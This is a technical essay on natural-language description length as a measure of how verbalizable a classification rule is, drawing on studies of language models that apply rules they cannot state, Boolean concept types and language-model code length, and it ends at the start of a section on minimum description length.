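# Natural-language description length as a measure of how verbalizable a rule is

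## Rules a model can apply and rules it can state

A rule is verbalizable to the degree that someone can describe it well enough for a reader to apply it. One candidate measure is natural-language description length, the length of the shortest adequate description in English. By this measure, a rule with a shorter description is more verbalizable. The measure is of interest for language models because a model can sort examples correctly by a rule and then describe the rule incorrectly or fail to describe it at all.

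Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave models trials from a dataset they call ArticulateRules. In one of these the model reads a list of five-word strings with labels, along with an assurance that a very simple pattern, explainable in plain English, lies behind the labels. Six of the strings are:

| String | Label |
|---|---|
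| broad save design number neighbor | true |
| brown direct feet feed stay | false |
| step big fast stream look | false |
| plain they wing number save | true |
| close close result could trade | false |
| laugh could guess melody design | true |

In the classification version of such a trial, the list ends with an unlabeled string, which the model has to label. In the articulation version, it ends with a question about the most likely pattern. The right answer here is that the input contains the word "design" or "save". But "contains 'number' or 'melody'" fits these six strings equally well, so the lists have to be longer. Sherburn and colleagues solved trials by hand and found that a person needed at least 16 strings, eight of each label, to work out every rule in the set. They gave the models 32 or more.

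This is a synthetic classification task, meaning that a program generates the inputs and computes their labels from a known rule, so whatever the model writes can be compared with the true rule. A rule is a function that assigns a label, usually true or false, to every input in a stated set. It can be thought of as a table with one line per input. For five-word strings over a vocabulary of a thousand words, the table would have a million billion lines, too many to print. The rule is still that table, and the sentence about "design" and "save" is only one way of expressing it.

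Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), point out that any rule built from "and", "or" and "not" has infinitely many descriptions, most of them with redundant clauses. For example, "*a* and *b*, or *a* and not *b*, or *b* and not *a*" picks out exactly the same cases as "*a* or *b*". Because only a rule's descriptions have lengths, a measure of description length has to specify a language and use the shortest description in it.

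An articulation is a statement, in words, of the rule a model or person is following. It is hard to know which rule a model is following, because an experimenter sees the labels and has to infer the rule from them. Sherburn and colleagues note that a model whose labels all fit the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" might really be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appeared in the test strings. They therefore also tested the models on strings altered with misspellings, synonyms or changes of case, which rules out some alternative rules but not all of them.

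A model articulates a rule successfully when its statement matches the rule. A person or a second model can compare the two for meaning, or the experimenter can apply the statement to the inputs and count how many labels it gets right. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports both kinds of comparison for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on rules about coloured shapes. For the rule "same color as all other objects of the same shape", GPT-4 offered a list: blue, or a triangle, or a green circle, or a yellow rectangle. That accounted for 58% of the known labels. The sentence "no object has the same shape but not the same color" accounted for all of them, because it is logically equivalent to the true rule, although it is phrased as a negative. Counting labels gives partial credit, unlike judging meaning, but it can also accept a statement that fits only the inputs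 tested. This may be rare in practice, since Sherburn and colleagues reviewed hundreds of articulations by hand and found none that differed from the intended rule and still described the model's labelling over a wide range of inputs.

### Why a model may fail to state a rule

Newer models still apply rules better than they state them. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The strongest models reached medal-level scores, but their weaknesses were much more visible when graders marked the stated rules as well as the answers. The models missed broad patterns that some human contestants had stated correctly, and often gave an example sentence where the marking scheme asked for a rule.

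A model's failure to state a rule has at least three possible explanations. The rule may be hard to put into words, so that any adequate statement of it is long or awkward. The model may never have learned the rule. Or it may have learned the rule but be unable to report it, or able to report it but not do so.

Sherburn and colleagues found clear cases of the last two. "Words are in alphabetical order" is a very short description, yet GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, labelled only 40% of test strings correctly under that rule, and 57% after further training, where guessing gives 50%. It had not learned the rule, so it had nothing to put into words. For "starts with the word *W*", further training brought GPT-3 to 100% correct labels, including on altered strings, but it never stated the rule correctly. Since this rule is easy to put into words and the model had learned to label the strings,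 the failure must lie in reporting. Sherburn and colleagues suggest that the training may have only attached a simple classifier to the model's last layer of activity, which its text-producing machinery could not describe, but they did not test this.

How reliably models report their rules also varies by model and from task to task. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* found that GPT-4 very consistently reports the rules it appears to use. In the olympiad problems, by contrast, models that had to explain each task separately sometimes gave contradictory analyses of the same phenomenon. *The IOL-AI Challenge* suggests that a model could in principle recover the right rules but did not always do so.

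Of the three explanations, only difficulty of wording concerns the rule itself. Once the language and the reader are fixed, that difficulty is the same for every model tested. It needs a separate measure, because calling a rule unverbalizable whenever a model fails to state it would make the explanation circular. With a measure based on the rule alone, an experimenter can take the rules that a model applies well and check whether it fails to state them more often as their descriptions get longer. If it fails just as often on rules with very short descriptions, wording is not the obstacle.

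People often start by asking a model which features of an input it relies on. If models tend not to state rules with long descriptions, the answer will leave out some criteria that affect the model's decisions, and measuring description length would help predict which ones.

### Eight objects and six types of rule

Five-word strings are awkward to work through by hand. The psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used a much smaller set of eight objects with three two-valued features, here red or blue, large or small, and square or round. A rule on this set is a table of eight true-or-false labels, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Of these, 70 label four objects true and four false. *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996) explains that these 70 rules fall into six types, and that rules of the same type share one abstract structure.

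*On the number of symmetry types of Boolean functions of n variables* defines two rules as the same type if permuting the features, or exchanging the two values of one or more features, turns one rule into the other. For example, exchanging red with blue turns "the red ones" into "the blue ones", and swapping the roles of colour and size turns "the red ones" into "the large ones", so all three rules are Type I.

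Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, give one labelling of each type in strings of zeros and ones. Put into colours, sizes and shapes, their six rules look like this:

| Type | The four true objects | Rules of this type |
|---|---|---|
| I | large red square, large red round, small red square, small red round | 6 |
| II | large red square, large red round, small blue square, small blue round | 6 |
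| III | large red square, large red round, small red square, large blue round | 24 |
| IV | large red square, large red round, small red square, large blue square | 8 |
| V | large red square, large red round, small red square, small blue round | 24 |
| VI | large red square, small red round, large blue round, small blue square | 2 |

In Type I, a single feature determines the label. In Type II, two features determine it together, and neither is informative alone. An object is true if it is large and red or small and blue, and its shape is irrelevant. Types III, IV and V are each "red" with an exception, in which the small red round object is false and one blue object is true. They share their other three true objects and differ only in which blue object is true.

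The Type VI rule in the table can be stated in one English sentence: an object is true if it has an odd number of the properties red, large and square. A reader can apply that sentence without seeing a list of the objects, though it requires counting. Nosofsky and Palmeri write that stating a Type VI rule basically amounts to listing the objects, and *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) likewise holds that learners must memorize every item with its category. Both statements are too strong as claims about what English can express.

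The counts follow from the structure of each type:

- Type I has three features to choose from and two values of each, which makes 6.
- Type II has three pairs of features, and for each pair two ways of matching up their values, again 6.
- A Type III rule is a chain of four objects in which each step changes a different feature. There are eight starting objects and six orders of change, and every chain can be read from either end, so 8 × 6 / 2 = 24.
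- Type IV consists of one object and the three that differ from it in a single feature. Any of the eight can be the centre, which makes 8.
- Type V takes one object, two of those three neighbours, and the object that differs from the first in everything: 8 × 3 = 24.
- In Type VI every true object differs from every other in exactly two features, and only 2 sets of four are like that.

These add up to 70. The types also suit the present question because two of the original studies recorded participants' statements of the rules as well as learning difficulty, which was lowest for Type I and highest for Type VI. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird recount that participants in these studies saw all eight objects already sorted and had to both formulate a rule for them and remember it.

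### Bits, codes and four ways to measure length

Description length can be measured in words or in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. If the eight objects are equally likely, picking one out takes three bits, one each for colour, size and shape.

A code pairs each possible message with a string of zeros and ones from which a receiver can recover the message. Suppose a sender repeatedly reports which of four objects has turned up, and the objects have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two digits per object would always be enough, but the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use only 1.75 digits on average. Short codewords are scarce, because once 0 stands for a whole message, every other codeword has to begin with 1, or the receiver could not tell where one message stops and the next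 begins. Giving the shortest codewords to the most likely objects therefore keeps the average length down.

The ideal length for a message of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, a quantity Pape and colleagues describe as the surprise of an event. It is 0 for an event that is certain, 1 for a probability of one half and 2 for one quarter, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. It need not be a whole number, although every codeword has a whole number of digits.

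If all 70 rules are equally likely, the ideal code uses log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits, for each of them, so the simple Type I rule takes as many bits as the Type VI rule. An efficient code can shorten the descriptions of some rules only by treating those rules as more likely and lengthening the descriptions of others. English is uneven in this way, since it has a single word for "red" but none for the Type VI rule above. The candidate measures differ in the language they use for descriptions and in how they count length.

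The most direct measure is the number of words in the shortest English description that lets a given reader label the inputs with at least a stated accuracy. Code length replaces the word count with minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to the description, so a predictable phrase gets a shorter code than an odd one with the same number of words. Among formal measures, which don't use English, Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the rule, and Boolean complexity is the number of feature mentions in its shortest and/or/not formula. The reachable fraction is the share of a set of rules that have an adequate description within a given length.

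## The shortest English description that lets a reader apply the rule

A word count means little until it is clear who has to understand the description, and how well. An exact definition needs a reader *R*, a probability distribution *P* over the inputs, and an error rate ε that the experimenter will tolerate. The effective description length of a rule *f* is then

*L*(*f*) = min { |*d*| : Pr[*R*(*d*, *x*) = *f*(*x*)] ≥ 1 − ε },

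where *x* is a random input from *P*, *d* is any permitted English description, |*d*| is its length, and *R*(*d*, *x*) is the label that the reader gives to *x* after reading *d*. With ε = 0.05, for example, *L*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description from which the reader labels at least 95% of inputs correctly. If no permitted description is good enough, the length is infinite.

The reader gets the description and an unlabelled input, but no labelled examples. With examples, a capable reader could do well on many rules given only the description "work out the pattern", and those rules would all have equally short descriptions. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) measures a similar quantity for sequences, the length of the shortest English prompt from which a language model produces the right continuation. In one version, the model is also given the start of the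 sequence. If the sequence starts 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the model can continue it without a prompt, so the measured length is zero, even though the description "odd numbers" is two words long.

### Choosing the reader, the inputs and the unit

Two readers can apply the same description differently. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird discuss an experiment in which participants read "It's red and it's square, or else it's red", where "or else" means that exactly one of the two clauses holds. Most participants wrongly listed red squares among the things described. A red square makes both clauses true, so the sentence covers only red things that are not square. On the eight objects of the running example, a logician would get every label right from this sentence, while a typical participant would mislabel the two red squares and score 75%. Both would label every object correctly from "Red but not square", which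 is also shorter.

The length of the shortest usable description depends on the reader, and this holds for language models too. Hernández-Orallo searched for prompts that would let small models continue sequences already screened for ambiguity. The search succeeded for 51 of 71 sequences with Qwen3-14B, but for only 32 of 76 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Many short prompts that worked with the larger model failed with the smaller one.

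The input distribution matters most when few inputs satisfy the rule. For example, only about 1% of random five-word strings from a thousand-word vocabulary satisfy the rule "contains 'design' or 'save'", so a reader who follows the description "always false" scores 99%. Under the definition above with ε = 0.05, the rule's effective length would be at most two words, as would that of every other rule about rare words. Drawing half the test inputs from each label fixes this, because "always false" then scores 50% and "contains 'design'" scores about 75%.

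Tolerating errors can also erase differences in description length between rules. Each of the eight objects accounts for 12.5% of the labels, so any ε below 0.125 requires the reader to label every object correctly. At ε = 0.25, the word "red" is adequate for the Type III, IV and V rules in the earlier table, so their descriptions are as short as Type I's.

Description length can be counted in words, characters or tokens. Words are easy to count and explain, but a long compound or a ten-digit number counts as one word. Counting characters avoids this but makes "rectangular" longer than "red". Tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, depend on the model. Hernández-Orallo rejects token counts because they assign about 17 bits to every token, however predictable, and uses probabilities instead, as the next section explains. Machine-learning researchers who extract if-then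 rules from data usually count the rules or the conditions in them, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). Those counts don't measure whether a reader can understand the conditions.

Finally, the experimenter has to decide which words a writer may use. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) reports that about 10% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others. An experimenter could restrict writers to such a core, so that they would have to replace any other word with its definition. "Cousin", for instance, would become the six words "child of an uncle or aunt", or more if "uncle" is also outside the core. The experimenter has to fix any such list before anyone picks the rule, because otherwise the writer and reader could agree on a new name for the rule and describe it in one word.

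### Drafting, testing and shortening

Since *L*(*f*) is a minimum over descriptions, it doesn't matter who wrote the shortest one, and another writer can lower the best length found so far but cannot raise it. But the writers need to know the true rule. *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019) reports an experiment in which a "teacher" studied 50 labelled pictures of creatures, worked out how to recognise a made-up species, and explained this to a "student" in an online chat. Both then labelled the same 50 new creatures. Students had seen no examples, but were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers.

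Students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, a student's answers differed from their own teacher's on 11.1 creatures out of 50, and from those of other teachers of the same concept on 13.5. A teacher who has learned the wrong rule may describe it well, but the length of that description then measures the wrong rule. Showing the writer the program that generates the labels, or another full statement of the rule, keeps failures of learning from affecting the measurement.

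A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the reader, the input distribution, the tolerance, the unit and the vocabulary.
2. Show several writers the true rule and collect several drafts from each.
3. Give each draft to the reader, together with inputs that no writer has seen. Use random inputs from *P*, and add adversarial inputs on which two drafts would lead to different labels.
4. Shorten every draft that passes, by deleting words, merging clauses or finding a shorter phrase.
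5. Test the shortened versions on new inputs, and return to step 4 with those that pass.
6. When no further cut survives, test the shortest description once more on inputs kept back for this purpose. If it fails, move on to the next shortest.

For the "design" and "save" rule, a first draft might be "the input contains the word 'design' or the word 'save'", which has ten words. "Contains 'design' or 'save'" has four and should pass. "'Design' or 'save'" has three and will probably pass if the reader knows that the task is about strings of words. Cutting the "or" leaves "'design', 'save'". A reader who takes the comma to mean "and" will label nearly every string false, so accuracy will drop to about 50%.

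Shortening a description can also introduce an error that only a few inputs reveal. In Hernández-Orallo's example, the eleven words "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each atomic element" become five, "enumerate first letter of elements". A reader could now take the letters from the elements' English names. This makes no difference for the first ten elements, hydrogen to neon, but the eleventh, sodium, gives N from its symbol Na and S from its name. Adversarial inputs are those that, like sodium, reveal the error. Because they may be very rare under *P*, they need a pass mark of their own.

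The tolerance determines how many test inputs are needed. A description with 95% accuracy passes *n* random inputs without a mistake with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. Sherburn and colleagues used 32 examples per rule, after finding that 15 left too large a standard error. That was enough for averaging scores, but a description with 95% accuracy would pass all 32 about one time in five. Even with 59 inputs, about 5% of such descriptions will pass by luck. A search that tries hundreds of drafts will accept some of these, so the last step uses fresh inputs.

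The shortest passing description found gives only an upper bound on a rule's effective length, because a shorter one that nobody tried might also pass. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰ possible five-word strings, far too many to test. Hernández-Orallo notes that finding the shortest prompt for a given output is intractable in general, and that existing search methods also give upper bounds. An experimenter comparing rules should give each one the same number of writers, drafts and rounds of shortening. Otherwise one rule may seem to need more words only because less effort went into shortening its description.

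In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) asked people to describe puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out how to turn the first grid of each pair into the second. A "describer" wrote instructions, and a "builder" had to produce the right grid for a new input from the instructions alone. At least one description succeeded for 354 of the 400 puzzles. Describers also had to solve the puzzle from their own text, and about a quarter of their attempts failed, compared with about half of the builders' attempts. Describers saw only the examples, so some of these failures occurred because the describer had not worked out the solution.

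Successful descriptions in that study were far from minimal. Remarks about which ideas were relevant, and checks that let builders tell whether they were on the right track, were each about as common as instructions. Someone looking for the shortest description would try to cut the remarks and checks. Whether the remaining instructions are enough depends on the reader, since describers seem to have added the rest to resolve ambiguities.

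Language models can draft descriptions cheaply and keep shortening them. In Hernández-Orallo's system, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, both generates the pattern and proposes shorter wordings of it, so the true rule is available to it from the start. The shortened text may work for a model but confuse a person. Neither study had people and models describe the same rules, so they don't show which of the two finds shorter descriptions. An experimenter can collect drafts from both people and models and test them all with the same reader. To limit the cost, Acquaviva and colleagues had a program decide, for each participant, whether to ask for new descriptions or test existing ones. They collected the whole dataset for $3,667, whereas a fixed 20 annotations per puzzle would have cost at least $10,800.

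### English descriptions of the six types

The table gives an ordinary description and a clipped description of one rule of each type. The Type II rule here combines colour with shape, so it is true of red round objects and blue square objects. The other five rules are the same as in the earlier table.

| Type | Ordinary description | Words | Clipped description | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1 | red | 1 |
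| II | exactly one of red and square | 6 | red rounds, blue squares | 4 |
| III | red if square, large if round | 6 | red squares, large rounds | 4 |
| IV | at least two of red, large and square | 8 | majority of red, large, square | 5 |
| V | red, but blue if small and round | 7 | small rounds blue, others red | 5 |
| VI | an odd number of red, large and square | 8 | odd number of red, large, square | 6 |

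All of these lengths are upper bounds. Type II takes only three words, "red xor square", for a reader who knows "xor", the programmers' word for "one or the other but not both". Any of the 70 rules can be described by listing the four objects that satisfy it, with three words for each, so no rule needs more than twelve words for a reader who can look an object up in a list.

Clipping can remove too much here as well. "Two of red, large, square" has the same number of words as the clipped Type IV description. But a reader may take "two" to mean exactly two and mislabel the large red square. That is one error in eight, so the description passes at ε = 0.125 but fails at any smaller ε.

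In Type VI, changing the colour, size or shape of any object always reverses its label, so someone who knows only two of the features can only guess. Yet the ordinary description has eight words, the same as for Type IV, because English has a familiar phrase for an odd number of things. In formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", the formula for Type VI is twice as long as the one for Type IV. The gap between description and list grows with the number of features. With ten features, "an odd number of" followed by their names takes 15 words, while a list of the 512 true objects at ten words each takes 5,120.

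### Accuracy as a function of length

Fixing the tolerance gives a single number, but that number doesn't show how accuracy rises as descriptions get longer. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the rule is "even", except that ten arbitrary numbers have the opposite label. A reader with no description has to guess and gets about 50% right. The one word "even" raises accuracy to 90%. "Even, but reverse 7" has four words and reaches 91%, and each further exception adds one word and one percentage point until the description is complete at thirteen words.

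With length on the horizontal axis, the curve rises almost vertically and then bends into a long, gentle slope. The measured length depends on the chosen tolerance. At ε = 0.1 the effective length is one word, at ε = 0.05 the best description of this form has eight, and at ε = 0 it has thirteen. Reporting the whole curve, or at least two or three points on it, avoids arguing over which length is the real one. An alternative is to add a penalty for errors to the length. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* describes a standard principle of this kind, which minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the data it leaves unexplained.

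The Type VI rule has a very different curve. A description that mentions only one or two of the features does no better than guessing, so there is no equivalent of "even" to start from. Two rules can have the same length at ε = 0 when only one of them has a good short approximation.

To measure how similar two images are, Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues traced curves of this kind in *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (2024). For each image, they looked for the caption within a length limit *C* that made the image most probable, then raised *C* and repeated the search. Effective description length reverses this calculation by fixing the misfit and minimizing the length.

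One of their examples compares a photograph of a small Fiat with one of a Ferrari. When *C* is low, a caption such as "Italian car brand" is the best for both, and the distance between the pictures is zero. At *C* = 36, the best captions are "Red Fiat 500 car" and "A Ferrari". Neither suits the other picture, so the distance is no longer zero. The more alike two pictures are, the longer the captions have to be before the distance rises above zero. To get a single number, the researchers take the area under the curve of distance against *C*, up to a fairly small *C*, because including longer captions made the result agree less well with people's judgements.

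When Achille and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model that describes images, for longer captions, it began to invent irrelevant details. They had it produce short fragments instead, and a search program joined these into longer and longer captions, keeping those that fitted best. Scoring every candidate with LLaVA took a lot of compute, so the search used a less demanding model. Writers of rule descriptions face the same problem and could work in the same way, using single conditions as the fragments and a small model for a rough first check.

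The resulting distances matched people's ratings of image similarity fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for CLIP, a widely used model for comparing images and text. This is only weak support for measuring length in words, because every caption in the benchmark tests had 20 tokens and the researchers calculated each caption's complexity from the captioning model's probabilities.

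Achille and colleagues also prove that the permitted descriptions must be restricted somehow. Suppose they include the instruction "search through all possible descriptions and use whichever fits this picture best", and the system that scores captions can carry it out. That instruction would then be an optimal description of every picture, and the distance between any two pictures would be zero. For this reason they limit descriptions to English sentences, though they accept that other restrictions are possible. With rules, withholding the labels from the reader prevents this problem, because the reader then can't tell which description fits best.

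### Hard cases

For whole numbers, "prime" is a complete description in one word. If the reader knows the word, a length of one is correct, and the rule is as easy to convey as "red". But the description is this short only because mathematicians named the property, so its length doesn't show that the rule is simple. If the vocabulary excludes "prime", the writer needs something like "greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself", which has ten words. Hernández-Orallo accepts names as legitimate and gives the example of "the kings and queens of England", a few common words from which a model can recover a long memorized list. Allowing names seems right for predicting whether a model will state its rule, because the model can use the name too, but the restricted vocabulary is better for comparing how complicated rules are.

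Suppose the true inputs are 40 numbers between 1 and 1,000 with nothing in common. An adequate description has to list them, so the measured length should be long. But if all numbers are equally likely to be tested, the measured length is short, because "none" is right 96% of the time. Drawing half the test inputs from the 40 true ones fixes this. "None" then scores 50%, each number listed adds 1.25 percentage points, and a reader needs 36 of them to reach 95%. The drawback is that this treats mistakes on rare inputs as seriously as mistakes on common ones. That is reasonable if the experimenter cares most about the exceptions, as they might when auditing a model that approves loans.

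The description length of a weighted sum is harder to judge. Suppose a lender multiplies twelve facts about an applicant by twelve coefficients and approves the loan if the total exceeds a threshold. At two words per term, plus a few for the threshold, the description takes under 30 words. That count is too low because it treats a coefficient as one word whether it has two digits or twelve. A single number can encode an entire rule. If writer and reader agree on an order for the eight objects, the eight labels form a binary number between 0 and 255, and "150" completely describes one of the 256 rules. Counting every digit as a word corrects this. The writer should also round the coefficients as far as the tolerance allows, so that only digits that affect the labels add to the length. A reader with a calculator can apply the full description, but someone working in their head probably can't,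 and the best description available to them may be a rough one like "high income, little debt".

If a writer pastes a line of Python into the description, a programmer or a language model may label every input correctly from it, and a line without spaces counts as one word. The result is then wrong, because it is a program length in a misleading unit. Restricting the vocabulary to dictionary words and numerals keeps code out, as does choosing readers who can't program. Both still allow step-by-step procedures, as they should. Acquaviva and colleagues found that people used loops, such as "keep going until", and true-or-false checks without being told to write anything like a program. A writer may spell out the Python in ordinary English, and its length is then counted in the same way as any other description's.

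Some rules are short to state but too hard for the reader to apply. "White wins with perfect play" has only five words, but no human reader can reliably apply it to chess positions. Its effective length is therefore much greater, or infinite. This is consistent with the definition of a verbalizable rule, but it groups the chess rule with rules that nobody can express at all. It could also lead us to predict wrongly that a model trained to label positions this way would struggle to state its rule, when the model might do so easily.

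One fix is to count the work of applying a description separately from its length. Hernández-Orallo adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens that a model processes and generates to reach its answer. This adds ten bits for a prompt that needs 1,024 tokens, and one more bit for each doubling. The added term increases the total for laborious rules without excluding them, but it doesn't help when the reader never reaches the right answer, as happened with Qwen3-8B on many of the harder sequences. For those rules, the experimenter has to find a stronger reader, such as a chess engine that takes instructions in English, and report the lengths for both readers.

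## Description length in bits under a language model

A token count assigns about 17 bits to every token because it treats all 100,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely, and log₂ 100,000 is about 17. In English text, a word the reader could have guessed adds far less. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a sequence in *Artificiality's First Exam* that begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Each term is the name of a month spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered. Under Qwen3-14B, given those five terms, the description "months" takes 23.2 bits and "months of the year" takes 26.4. The three extra words add 3.2 bits, while a token count would add about 51.

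Code length uses the probabilities directly. For a description *d* with tokens *d*₁ … *d*ₙ, it is

*c*(*d*) = −Σ log₂ *P*(*d*ᵢ | *d*₁ … *d*ᵢ₋₁),

where *P* is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so *c*(*d*) is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. If the model first reads some other text *t*, such as a list of labelled examples, the result is the conditional code length *c*(*d* | *t*).

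In the running example, "at least two of red, large and square" (Type IV) and "an odd number of red, large and square" (Type VI) both have eight words. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and are powers of two to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Type IV | Probability | Bits | Type VI | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at | 1/64 | 6 | an | 1/32 | 5 |
| least | 1/4 | 2 | odd | 1/256 | 8 |
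| two | 1/8 | 3 | number | 1/2 | 1 |
| of | 1/2 | 1 | of | 1/2 | 1 |
| red, large and square | 1/2048 | 11 | red, large and square | 1/2048 | 11 |
| Total | | 23 | Total | | 26 |

Each description has nine tokens, counting the comma, so at 17 bits per token each would be about 150 bits long. Under the language model, they are 23 and 26 bits long. "Least" adds few bits because it often follows "at", whereas "odd" adds more because many other words could follow "an". A length of 23 bits means that the model would produce that exact description about once in eight million attempts.

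### One model to price the description, another to carry it out

A cheap description is no use unless it works. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines complexity with two models. A pricing model *M* computes the code length of a description, and an executing model *V* follows the description. If *V* has to produce an output *s* and can see a context *t*, the complexity of *s* is

*K*(*s* | *t*) = min { *c*ₘ(*p* | *t*) : *V*(*p* | *t*) = *s* },

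which is the code length, under *M*, of the cheapest description *p* that makes *V* produce *s*. For a sequence, *t* holds the visible terms and *s* the ones that come next. For a rule, *s* would be the correct labels for a list of test inputs, and *V* would be the reader. Using two models has a practical advantage, because pricing requires token probabilities, which are often unavailable for the strongest commercial models. A small open model can price a description that a stronger closed model carries out.

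Another version adds the computation term mentioned earlier, log₂ τ for a run of τ tokens. The reason for this term comes from a search procedure devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Someone who tries descriptions from most to least probable needs up to about 2ᶜ attempts to reach one with a code length of *c* bits. If each attempt takes τ steps, the whole search takes about 2ᶜ × τ steps, and the logarithm of that is *c* + log₂ τ. For the backwards months, the working description with the fewest bits in Qwen3-14B's trials was "Month names reversed", at 39.5 bits. The model used 1,792 tokens to carry it out, which adds 10.8 bits, for a total of 50.3.

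In both versions the executing model is given the context as well as the description, so *K* is zero for any sequence it can continue unaided, such as the odd numbers mentioned earlier. Qwen3-14B and a second model used to count bits, Phi-4-reasoning, could each continue the same 28 sequences when given some description, and Qwen3-14B continued 15 of these without one. The totals for those 15 were 8 to 13 bits, all from computing steps, although writing out the full rule for such an easy sequence takes about 50 to 100 bits.

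This is a serious problem for measuring verbalizability, because the conditional version can't distinguish a rule that a model can apply but not state from one it can both apply and state. GPT-3 needed no description to label strings by "starts with the word *W*", though Sherburn and colleagues could not get it to state that rule. With GPT-3 as the executing model, the complexity of those labels is therefore zero, as it would be for a rule that GPT-3 could also explain. To measure how hard a rule is to put into words, the experimenter has to make the executing model work from the description alone. Hernández-Orallo also computes this unconditional version, which is 128.3 bits for the backwards months.

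An experimenter could still show the examples to the model that computes code lengths, to measure how probable a correct description is once a model has seen the data. But if that model is also the one under test, the result is too close to articulation success itself to be a useful predictor of it. For example, if the correct statement has a code length of 3 bits after the model has read the examples and a question about the rule, the model will write that statement one time in eight.

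### Ruling out rival descriptions

The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. The two descriptions are about equally long, so neither answer is clearly right. Hernández-Orallo rejects such sequences and requires a sequence to be "unquestionable", meaning that all the simplest or nearly simplest descriptions of the visible terms give the same next terms.

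"Close" means within the smallest number of bits needed for a clause that adds an exception, which is 20.6 for Qwen3-14B. Without such a limit, no sequence would qualify, because adding "except that the sixth is 40" to "the odd numbers" creates a rival.

Another sequence alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday, and so on. The shortest full description that the search found is 131.5 bits long, so a competing description counts if it takes at most 152.1 bits. After five terms, "repeat these five terms" takes 138.9 bits, so the sequence doesn't yet qualify. By the thirteenth term, a description of that kind has to reproduce a much longer list. The shortest one takes 165.0 bits, so the sequence qualifies.

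Classification tasks need the same check. The six example strings also fit the rule "contains 'number' or 'melody'", which takes about as many bits to describe as the true rule. A model that gives this rival rule after seeing only those six strings may just have chosen the other reasonable reading.

### How well complexity predicts correct continuations

Hernández-Orallo tested whether models fail more often on sequences with higher complexity. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 sequence rules in English and then followed each one in two rounds of three attempts. For 107 of the rules, at least two attempts in each round gave the same sequence. When complexity was measured in bits under Qwen3-14B, the test used the 51 of these rules that were unquestionable and whose sequences Qwen3-14B could continue, with or without a description. Their complexities ranged from 8 to 380 bits, including the computing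 steps.

Twelve other models then had to give the next five terms of each sequence from the visible terms, without any description. They ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model had three attempts per sequence, and an attempt counted only if all five terms were right.

The models were less likely to continue a sequence correctly the more complex it was. The Spearman correlation between complexity and the share of correct attempts was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. For individual models, the correlations ranged from −0.37 to −0.75.

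Simpler measures came close to the conditional code length's −0.79. The number of characters in the original English rule gave −0.68, and the unconditional code length gave −0.69. Hernández-Orallo estimates that the difference between the results for the conditional and unconditional code lengths could lie anywhere from −0.23 to +0.01, so 51 sequences are too few to show that the conditional measure is better. Leaving out the computing steps barely changed the result for the conditional code length, which was then −0.78.

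Unconditional code length is the suitable version for measuring verbalizability, but here it predicted performance no better than a character count did, which is discouraging for the measure. With the other two models used to compute code length, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, the character count did worse, at −0.41 and −0.36, while conditional complexity with computing steps gave −0.53 and −0.72. Those results come from different, smaller sets of 32 and 38 sequences.

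The test also didn't require any of the twelve models to state a rule, and a model can continue a sequence correctly without having found the rule. In one of the hard sequences, every block of eight terms eventually appears twice, and Hernández-Orallo says that noticing this repetition was enough to get the next five terms. Models often seem to fail when they are asked to state a pattern. Hernández-Orallo describes an earlier test, SuperARC, in which models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly gave the equivalent of "print the sequence".

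### When a description pays for itself

A description costs bits, but it also saves bits, because a reader who has it can predict the labels. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains how to put the two on one scale with a two-part code. The first part describes a hypothesis *H*, and the second describes the data *D* with the help of *H*. The best hypothesis is the one that minimizes the total,

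*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*).

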